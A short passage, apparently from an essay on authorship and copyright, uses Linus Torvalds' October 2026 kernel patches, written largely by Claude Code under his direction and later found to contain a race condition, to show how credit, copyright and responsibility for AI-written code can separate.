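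Torvalds' own work shows how these roles can separate. In October 2026 he posted ten patches to speed up cases in which many processors read the same file at once. According to The New Stack, as quoted by Slashdot, Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and Torvalds ran the speed tests himself. Under the Copyright Office's criteria, he may have little copyright in the implementation, yet the press credited him with it. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. Torvalds handed responsibility for further development of the code to Kiryl Shutsemau, another kernel developer who had worked on the same problem.
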